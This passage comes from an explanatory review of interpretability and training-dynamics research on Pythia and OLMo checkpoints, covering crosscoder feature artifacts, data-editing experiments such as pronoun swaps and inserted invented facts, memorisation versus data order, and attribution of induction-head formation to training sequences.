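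He and colleagues tested how such settings affect features by training four models with 31 million weights. Halving the warm-up did not change when the typical feature in the output table peaked. Raising the table's own learning rate from a quarter of its normal value to four times normal moved the peak earlier, from step 128 to step 32. When a feature peaks in the output table can therefore depend on the optimizer's settings as well as on the text. For OLMo 2 7B, they estimated that the reorganisation happened between steps 9,000 and 28,000, but this result was not clearly distinguishable from chance (p = 0.12).

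All three feature studies report that features for single tokens appear before more abstract ones. Ge and colleagues emphasise features that last, while Bayazit and colleagues emphasise features that lose or gain importance. These findings are compatible, because a feature can remain in the activations after it stops mattering for agreement. Ge and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both find that feature directions keep drifting after the features form. Ge and colleagues found that some features form abruptly and others gradually, whereas Xu and colleagues found that most form gradually, but the two studies used different measures, layers and models.

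### Features in random weights

Features found at step 0 can't have been learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary autoencoders on Pythia models with random weights, including the published step 0 checkpoints. A separate language model wrote an explanation of each feature, then tried to use the explanation to pick out the tokens that activate the feature. In many settings, especially with larger Pythia models, it did about as well for random models as for trained ones.

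Most features in the random models responded to one or a few tokens. A random network still gives "Oslo" different activations from "Norway", and an autoencoder can find that difference. When Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred, the scores fell to near chance. In later layers, features became less tied to single tokens in trained models but not in random ones.

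Crosscoders seem to pick up the same structure, since Ge and colleagues found mostly initialisation features in the first two layers of Pythia-160M. Token features therefore come first partly because the embeddings supply them before training starts. The order in which features form during training is better evidence about learning. A sensible explanation of a feature at an early checkpoint is not enough to show that the feature was learned, so researchers should compare it with what the same method finds at step 0.

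### Features that the penalty hides

The L1 penalty can make a shared feature look exclusive to one checkpoint. Suppose a feature's true strength is 0.1 at an early checkpoint and 1 at a late one. If fᵢ is 1 and λ is 0.3, the crosscoder chooses the early length d to minimise

(0.1 − d)² + 0.3 × d

The minimum is at d = 0, because setting d to 0 reduces the penalty by more than it increases the error. The late length also shrinks, but only from 1 to 0.85. The feature then seems absent early on, although it was present at a tenth of its later strength.

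Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, call this complete shrinkage. They also describe latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder uses other features to represent the same thing in one of the models. To detect both, they take a feature that seems exclusive to one model and find the multiple of it that best fits the other model's activations. If the feature really is exclusive, the multiple should be close to zero.

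An L1 crosscoder used to compare the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, identified 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat version, but many of them failed this test. A crosscoder that keeps a fixed number of the strongest features per batch of text, with no penalty on length, largely avoided the problem. Nobody appears to have repeated this comparison on training checkpoints, but the loss function causes the problem, so there is no obvious reason why checkpoints would avoid it.

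Bayazit and colleagues give a loss with an L1 penalty, so their crosscoders are the most likely to shrink a weak feature to zero. RelIE doesn't correct for this, because it measures the effect of setting a feature to zero, and there is none at a checkpoint where the crosscoder has already shrunk the feature away. Ge and colleagues use a penalty that levels off for large values, so it shrinks strong features less. But near zero it rises almost as steeply as L1, so it could still hide a feature while it is weak and make it seem to form later and more suddenly than it did.

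Ge and colleagues ran one check that suggests shrinkage was not widespread. For the features of a 6,144-feature crosscoder, they trained a separate probe at each checkpoint to predict whether the feature was active. The probes' errors had an average correlation of −0.87 with the feature's length. Widespread shrinkage would have weakened this correlation, because the probes would have detected features whose length was zero.

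### The choice of checkpoints

If a crosscoder covers steps 512, 2,000 and 143,000, a feature that is new at step 143,000 could have formed at any point after step 2,000, which is the last 98.6% of training. Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of checkpoints can influence their conclusions.

How many features seem to fade depends mostly on whether the earliest checkpoints are included. In Pythia 1B's output table, He and colleagues classed 24% of the features as early features that decay. When they fitted the crosscoder only to checkpoints from step 256 onwards, the share fell to 0.02%. By contrast, Ge and colleagues found nearly the same overall pattern after dropping every other checkpoint, which left several early ones in place.

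More checkpoints between steps 512 and 2,000 would help settle how suddenly features form. The 160M model that Dahiya and Blondin retrained has 29 checkpoints in that range, but nobody seems to have trained a crosscoder on them yet.

Outsiders can recheck some existing results. Bayazit et al. released their crosscoders, annotations and code, so anyone could run the test for hidden features on them. They estimate that training a new crosscoder on three checkpoints of a 1B model takes about 12 hours on one GPU. He et al. released their dictionaries, code and 31M checkpoints. Ge et al. and Xu et al. offer code but mention no trained dictionaries, so checking an individual feature from those studies means retraining the autoencoders or crosscoders, which may produce a different list of features.

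## What happens when the training data are changed?

The frequency studies couldn't show whether mentions of a fact cause a model to know it, because testing that requires training on changed text. Retraining a whole model is expensive, so researchers often fork a run instead, resuming training from a checkpoint and changing only a stretch of the text that follows.

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, turn this into a procedure. They choose test items on which the model already shows the behaviour, such as capitals it gets right, and look for documents that might be responsible among those it was trained on between two checkpoints. Then they edit those documents, retrain from the earlier checkpoint on the edited data, and test the same items again. If the behaviour changes, the edited property is one of its causes, but there may be others, as there were in their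 own studies of facts and gender bias.

An edit to the training data can easily be too small to matter. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) found that changing 0.001% of the data generally had no measurable effect, while changing 5% slightly raised the validation loss. Over 1,000 steps of Pythia training, those percentages would be about 10 and 51,000 sequences.

### What a continued run needs

Continuing a training run exactly requires the optimizer state as well as the weights. Pythia's optimizer, Adam, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of recent slopes of the loss and one of their squares. In Pythia, the slower average keeps 95% of its old value at each step, so less than 1% of that value is left after 100 steps. A researcher who restarts without the optimizer state therefore loses little stored information, but the first updates can be erratic and may move the weights to values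 they would not otherwise have reached.

The OLMo column below relies on work by Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), who restarted the training of first-generation OLMo models in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*

| What the run needs | Pythia | First OLMo models |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Public | Public, though early 1B checkpoints were 10,000 steps apart |
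| Optimizer state | EleutherAI used it in 2023, but the paper does not list it among the released files | Public |
| Place in the learning-rate schedule | Follows from the step number and the published settings | Public |
| Position in the data | Public batches and script | Public batch order |
| Random-number state | Hardly matters, because dropout is zero | Not on Chang and colleagues' list |

Pythia doesn't use dropout, which randomly switches off activations during training, so little randomness remains once the data order is fixed. Repeating one of Pythia's fp16 runs also requires the loss scale, a factor that the software multiplies the loss by to keep small gradients from rounding to zero. The software adjusts this factor during training, so a run that resets it may skip different updates from the original run.

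As with OLMo 2, researchers can look for Pythia's optimizer state in checkpoints saved in the developer's own training format. If anything needed for the restart is missing, a new run on the original text becomes an even more important control, because it will have the same restart errors as the run on changed text.

### Swapping pronouns in Pythia

In the 2023 Pythia paper, Biderman and colleagues resumed training the deduplicated 70M, 410M, 1.4B and 6.9B models from about step 133,000, with 21 billion tokens (7% of training) left. The models trained on the same text as before, except that feminine pronouns replaced masculine ones. In a second run, the 1.4B model trained on the changed text for the last 63 billion tokens, or 21% of training.

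The deduplicated models were on their second pass through the corpus by then, so they had already trained on all of this text with its original pronouns. The experiment therefore tests how far late training can override earlier training. A model trained only on the edited text might behave differently.

WinoBias tests whether a model links occupations to gender. In the version used here, each question gives a sentence about, for example, a mover and a librarian, and the model must choose whether "him" or "her" can replace "the librarian". The score is the share of questions on which it picks the stereotyped pronoun, so 0.5 means no bias. The swap lowered this score at every model size, and the 6.9B model's score fell from above 0.5 to below it.

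A model's score can fall even if the gender it associates with librarians hasn't changed. After billions of tokens with hardly any masculine pronouns, a model might prefer "her" everywhere. If "him" and "her" are the stereotyped answer equally often, a model that always says "her" will score exactly 0.5 and appear unbiased. This preference can't explain the 6.9B model's score below 0.5 unless the questions are unbalanced. Separate scores for the two pronouns would help show whether a model simply prefers "her".

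CrowS-Pairs measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyped of two versions of a sentence. The swap also reduced this share, most clearly in the larger models, which were initially more biased. The scores fluctuated considerably during training, and Biderman and colleagues could not tell whether the bias was really changing or the benchmark was unreliable. Accuracy on LAMBADA, where the model must predict the last word of a passage, did not drop much, so the models could still follow ordinary text.

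All three benchmarks measure behaviour. Biderman and colleagues did not examine the internals of the models they retrained on swapped pronouns, and none of the other studies described here examined those models. One could train a probe on the activations at "librarian" and compare the original and retrained models. If the probe still detected the old association, the swap had probably changed the choice of pronoun more than what the model represents about occupations.

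Nadkarni and colleagues made a narrower edit, swapping pronouns only in documents that mention the professions being tested. This changes the overall balance of pronouns much less, so any effect is easier to attribute to the professions. They conclude that these documents don't fully account for the model's bias.

### Inserting invented facts into OLMo

Real facts are hard to use in this kind of experiment because the training data may already contain them in a form that the search missed. Chang and colleagues (a different group from the one that tracked a million tokens through training) avoided this problem by having GPT-4 write 120 descriptions of things that don't exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars. They resumed training OLMo 7B and 1B from checkpoints at about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, and inserted the descriptions into the training text.

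Chang and colleagues inserted 40 of the descriptions into the training data ten times in the same words, at intervals of 100 steps. They inserted another 40 ten times in different wordings, and the last 40 only once. After 1,000 steps, training continued on ordinary text for another 1,500. At each step, they recorded the log-probability of phrases that completed sentences. Some sentences came directly from a description, some paraphrased it, and others required the model to combine several of its statements.

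After each exposure, the log-probability rose at once, reached a peak within 50 steps, and then declined. The peak comes a little late because the optimizer's running averages spread an update over several steps. If the next exposure came before the gain had disappeared, the new gain was added to what was left. Chang and colleagues measured how much remained after the last exposure:

retained share = (log-probability now − log-probability before the first exposure) / (log-probability at the last peak − log-probability before the first exposure)

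The share is 1 at the peak and 0 once the model has lost everything it gained. It fell by a roughly constant amount each time the number of steps since the peak grew tenfold. (The paper calls this a power law, but a straight line against the logarithm of time is logarithmic decay.) These are the amounts for the 7B model restarted at 500 billion tokens:

| Test sentence | Same words, 2,048 sequences per step | New wordings, 2,048 | Same words, 128 | New wordings, 128 |
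|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Paraphrased | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Combining statements | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

At 0.25, the model loses a quarter of its gain between the 10th and 100th steps after the peak, and another quarter between the 100th and 1,000th.

Repeating the same wording produced larger gains than varying it, even on paraphrased sentences, but those gains faded faster. By step 2,000, the two methods had reached similar levels. Chang and colleagues suggest that this faster fading explains why deduplication helps. At the 1.5-trillion-token checkpoint, however, the gains from both methods faded equally fast on paraphrased sentences, and the gains from varied wording faded faster on sentences that combined statements (0.19 compared with 0.16).

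Forgetting seems to depend largely on how many updates have happened since the model saw the text. Chang and colleagues extended the fitted lines to estimate when the gain from seeing a text would disappear. For sentences repeated word for word, the gain would last about 25,000 steps with 2,048 sequences per step and 10,800 steps with 128, a factor of 2.3. Measured in tokens, the difference is 37-fold (about 105 billion versus 2.8 billion), mostly because a large step contains sixteen times as many tokens. Large batches still help with a fact that occurs at a fixed rate in the text, because fewer updates separate its occurrences.

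Even the factor of 2.3 is uncertain. The small-batch runs started with a fresh optimizer state, which made their first steps unstable. All the runs stopped about 1,500 steps after the last exposure, so the figure of 25,000 steps is extrapolated well beyond the measurements.

From these end points, Chang and colleagues propose a "learnability threshold". If the gap between mentions of a fact is longer than the threshold, the model forgets each mention before the next and never learns the fact, however long it trains. This would help explain the correlations between frequency and knowledge, but the threshold can't be very exact. In the earlier study of linear maps, stars and their constellations co-occurred about 21 times in some 2 trillion tokens, or roughly once every 100 billion tokens. That is very close to the estimated threshold, yet OLMo 7B gave the right constellation for most of the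 stars.

The gain per exposure was larger in the 7B model than in the 1B model, but no larger at late checkpoints than at early ones. Longer training apparently adds factual knowledge by exposing the model to more facts more often, not by making it learn each one faster. The experiment recorded only log-probabilities, so it doesn't show where in the model the invented facts are stored.

### Memorisation and the order of the text

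Researchers can answer some questions about training text from the published checkpoints alone, such as whether a model is more likely to memorise text from the end of training than from the beginning. Biderman and colleagues expected this, because a model has less time to absorb late text into its general knowledge.

Biderman and colleagues tested whether the order of the training data affects what a model memorises. They gave the standard and deduplicated 12B models the first 32 tokens of each training sequence and counted the sequence as memorised if the model produced the next 32 exactly. If order doesn't matter, memorised sequences should occur at random but at a steady rate throughout training, so the number per batch should follow a Poisson distribution. The counts for both models fit this distribution very closely, and the researchers concluded that order has little effect on memorisation.

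This test would easily miss a gradual trend. Suppose a batch of 512 sequences contains five memorised ones on average, and the average drifts from 4.5 to 5.5 over the whole of training. Chance alone gives the counts a variance of 5, and the drift adds only 0.08, too little to notice when comparing the distribution of counts with a Poisson curve. Plotting the counts against the training step would be a better way to look for a trend.

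Lesci and colleagues approached the question with the method mentioned earlier, which compares a model's gain on text it trained on with its gain on held-out text. Let Y be the average log-probability of a group of sequences. For sequences that the model trained on just before checkpoint g, the estimate at a later checkpoint c is

memorisation = [Y(c) − Y(g − 1)] for the trained group − [Y(c) − Y(g − 1)] for the held-out group

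where g − 1 is the last checkpoint before the model trained on them. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Here is an example with invented numbers for sequences used between steps 9,000 and 10,000:

| | Step 9,000 | Step 10,000 | Step 35,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained group | −5,000 | −4,960 | −4,850 |
| Held-out group | −5,050 | −5,025 | −4,903 |
| Gain of trained group since step 9,000 | | 40 | 150 |
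| Gain of held-out group since step 9,000 | | 25 | 147 |
| Memorisation | | 15 | 3 |

The model predicts the trained group much better at step 35,000 than at step 9,000, but nearly all of that improvement is general and also occurs in the held-out group. Comparing the two groups at step 10,000 would give a difference of 65, but 50 of that existed before the model had trained on either group, because the held-out text happens to be harder.

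The method assumes that the trained sequences would have improved as much as the held-out ones if the model hadn't trained on them. It also assumes that training on a sequence has no effect before it happens. Copies of a passage elsewhere in the corpus could distort the estimates, so Lesci and colleagues used the deduplicated models and based their main results on the first pass through the text. They sampled 100 sequences from each stretch of 1,000 steps, along with 2,000 held-out sequences. The results are averages for a stretch of training, so they can't show whether the model memorised a particular passage.

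How strongly the model memorised a text depended on when in training it saw the text. Memorisation measured at the next checkpoint was stronger early in training and followed the learning rate, as expected given that larger updates change the model more. Much of this memorisation then faded, and after about 25,000 steps the amount left was roughly constant. Larger models retained more, while the 70M model retained nothing detectable. At step 95,000, near the end of the first pass, the model had memorised the most recent text best. Lesci and colleagues think the lower learning rate late in training protects recent text from being overwritten.

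The first measurement probably misses the peak, because the nearest checkpoint can come as many as 1,000 steps after the model trained on a sequence. In the experiment with invented facts, OLMo had lost much of its gain by then.

Lesci and colleagues acknowledge that their result differs from that of Biderman and colleagues, and suggest that the measures and statistics are responsible. Both results can be right about what they measured. Models rarely continue a passage exactly for 32 tokens, and when they do, the passage may be a licence notice or a list of numbers that they can complete because similar text occurs throughout the corpus. Such passages would be spread evenly over training whatever the effect of order. The average log-probability, by contrast, is sensitive to slight memorisation of ordinary text. One could take each passage that the 12B model can complete and check whether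 it could already do so at the checkpoint before the passage appeared in training. If it could for most of them, the even spread is little evidence about the effect of order.

For now, the evidence that order matters is stronger, because the difference-in-differences method accounts for how predictable the text is. Both papers suggest putting sensitive text early in training, Lesci and colleagues because they expect the model to forget more of it, and Biderman and colleagues because they want developers to have time to notice that the model has memorised it.

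The same method could help settle whether EleutherAI trained the deduplicated 2.8B model on the batches listed for it. If EleutherAI used other text, the model should show no memorisation of those batches.

*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* takes up the role of order with a different estimate.

The 2026 paper samples sequences from the training batches between checkpoints. It also includes runs of 160M-parameter models that change only the data order or only the starting weights. It reports broadly consistent findings across these runs and six model sizes.

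### Changing the text to move a circuit

The studies so far changed or tracked behaviour. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, changed the training text of Pythia models from 14M to 160M and measured what happened to attention heads. They first estimated which training sequences help a particular head to form:

influence of a sequence = −(slope of f) × H⁻¹ × (slope of the loss on the sequence)

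For an induction head, f measures how much the head's output raises the score of the correct token in repeated random text. The slope of the loss, with respect to that head's weights only, shows how training on the sequence would move those weights. The slope of f, with respect to the same weights, shows which movements would make the head copy better. H, the curvature of the loss, rescales the result. A sequence scores highly if training on it should push the head towards copying.

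Lesci and colleagues point out that such formulas assume a bowl-shaped loss and a model that has finished training, and neither is true of a language model in the middle of training. But Chen and colleagues don't have to rely on the formula, because they used it only to choose sequences and then retrained. In the period when the heads form, they either repeated the highest-scoring sequences or removed those sequences' effect on the weights, changing at most 10% of the samples.

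Removing these sequences delayed or weakened the induction heads, and repeating them made the heads form sooner. Removing or repeating random sequences had little effect. Previous-token heads responded the same way. Many of the chosen sequences were highly repetitive, including XML, LaTeX, database entries and meaningless strings such as "AczgAczgAczg". In every case, the heads eventually reached similar scores, so the changes mainly affected when they formed.

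It now looks unlikely, at least for the 14M model, that one unusually repetitive stretch of Pythia's text set off the change seen at every size. Chen and colleagues found influential sequences spread evenly through the training text they examined. When they replaced those from steps 1,400 to 1,500 with influential ones from earlier or later, the replacements worked too. Induction scores kept rising even when they masked 95% of the samples in that window.

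The in-context learning score changed along with the heads. Chen and colleagues call this direct causal evidence that induction heads drive in-context learning, which overstates the result. Training on repetitive text favors any mechanism that uses earlier tokens, so removing that text could weaken the heads and lower the score separately. They acknowledge that hidden common causes remain possible. Comparing against equally repetitive sequences with little estimated influence on the heads would test the claim better than comparing against random sequences. Their score also measures loss rather than few-shot performance, and the 1B model trained without a reward for copying did about as well as usual on few-shot tasks.

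Chen and colleagues then had a language model write programs that generate text with the same repetitive patterns. Adding this text raised the induction score at the end of the test period from 0.432 to 0.485 in the 14M model and from 0.508 to 0.558 in the 160M model. Text based on patterns from the 160M model itself raised that model's score only to 0.521. They think this suggests that the same patterns are useful at every model size, but one batch of generated text may just have been better than another.

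A model whose circuits form early might still benefit after the heads in other models have caught up. *What Should Data Teach?* (2026) chose early training text that helps such circuits form, then returned to ordinary training. The model kept an advantage in validation loss up to 100 billion tokens. This doesn't conflict with head scores that converge, because the lasting advantage is in the loss.

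OLMo 2 is a less controlled case, because its developers changed the text themselves at midtraining. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) searched for circuits at ten checkpoints of the 1B model. On the John and Mary task, the circuit's necessity, a measure of how much the model depends on it, was 50–70% from 9 billion tokens to the end of the first stage, but 9–13% after midtraining. The model may have started doing the task another way, or using more components for it.

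As with other changes at midtraining, the falling learning rate could be the cause instead of the new text. Comparing circuits in Olmo 3's experimental midtraining checkpoints might help separate the two, if those runs had the same learning-rate schedule.
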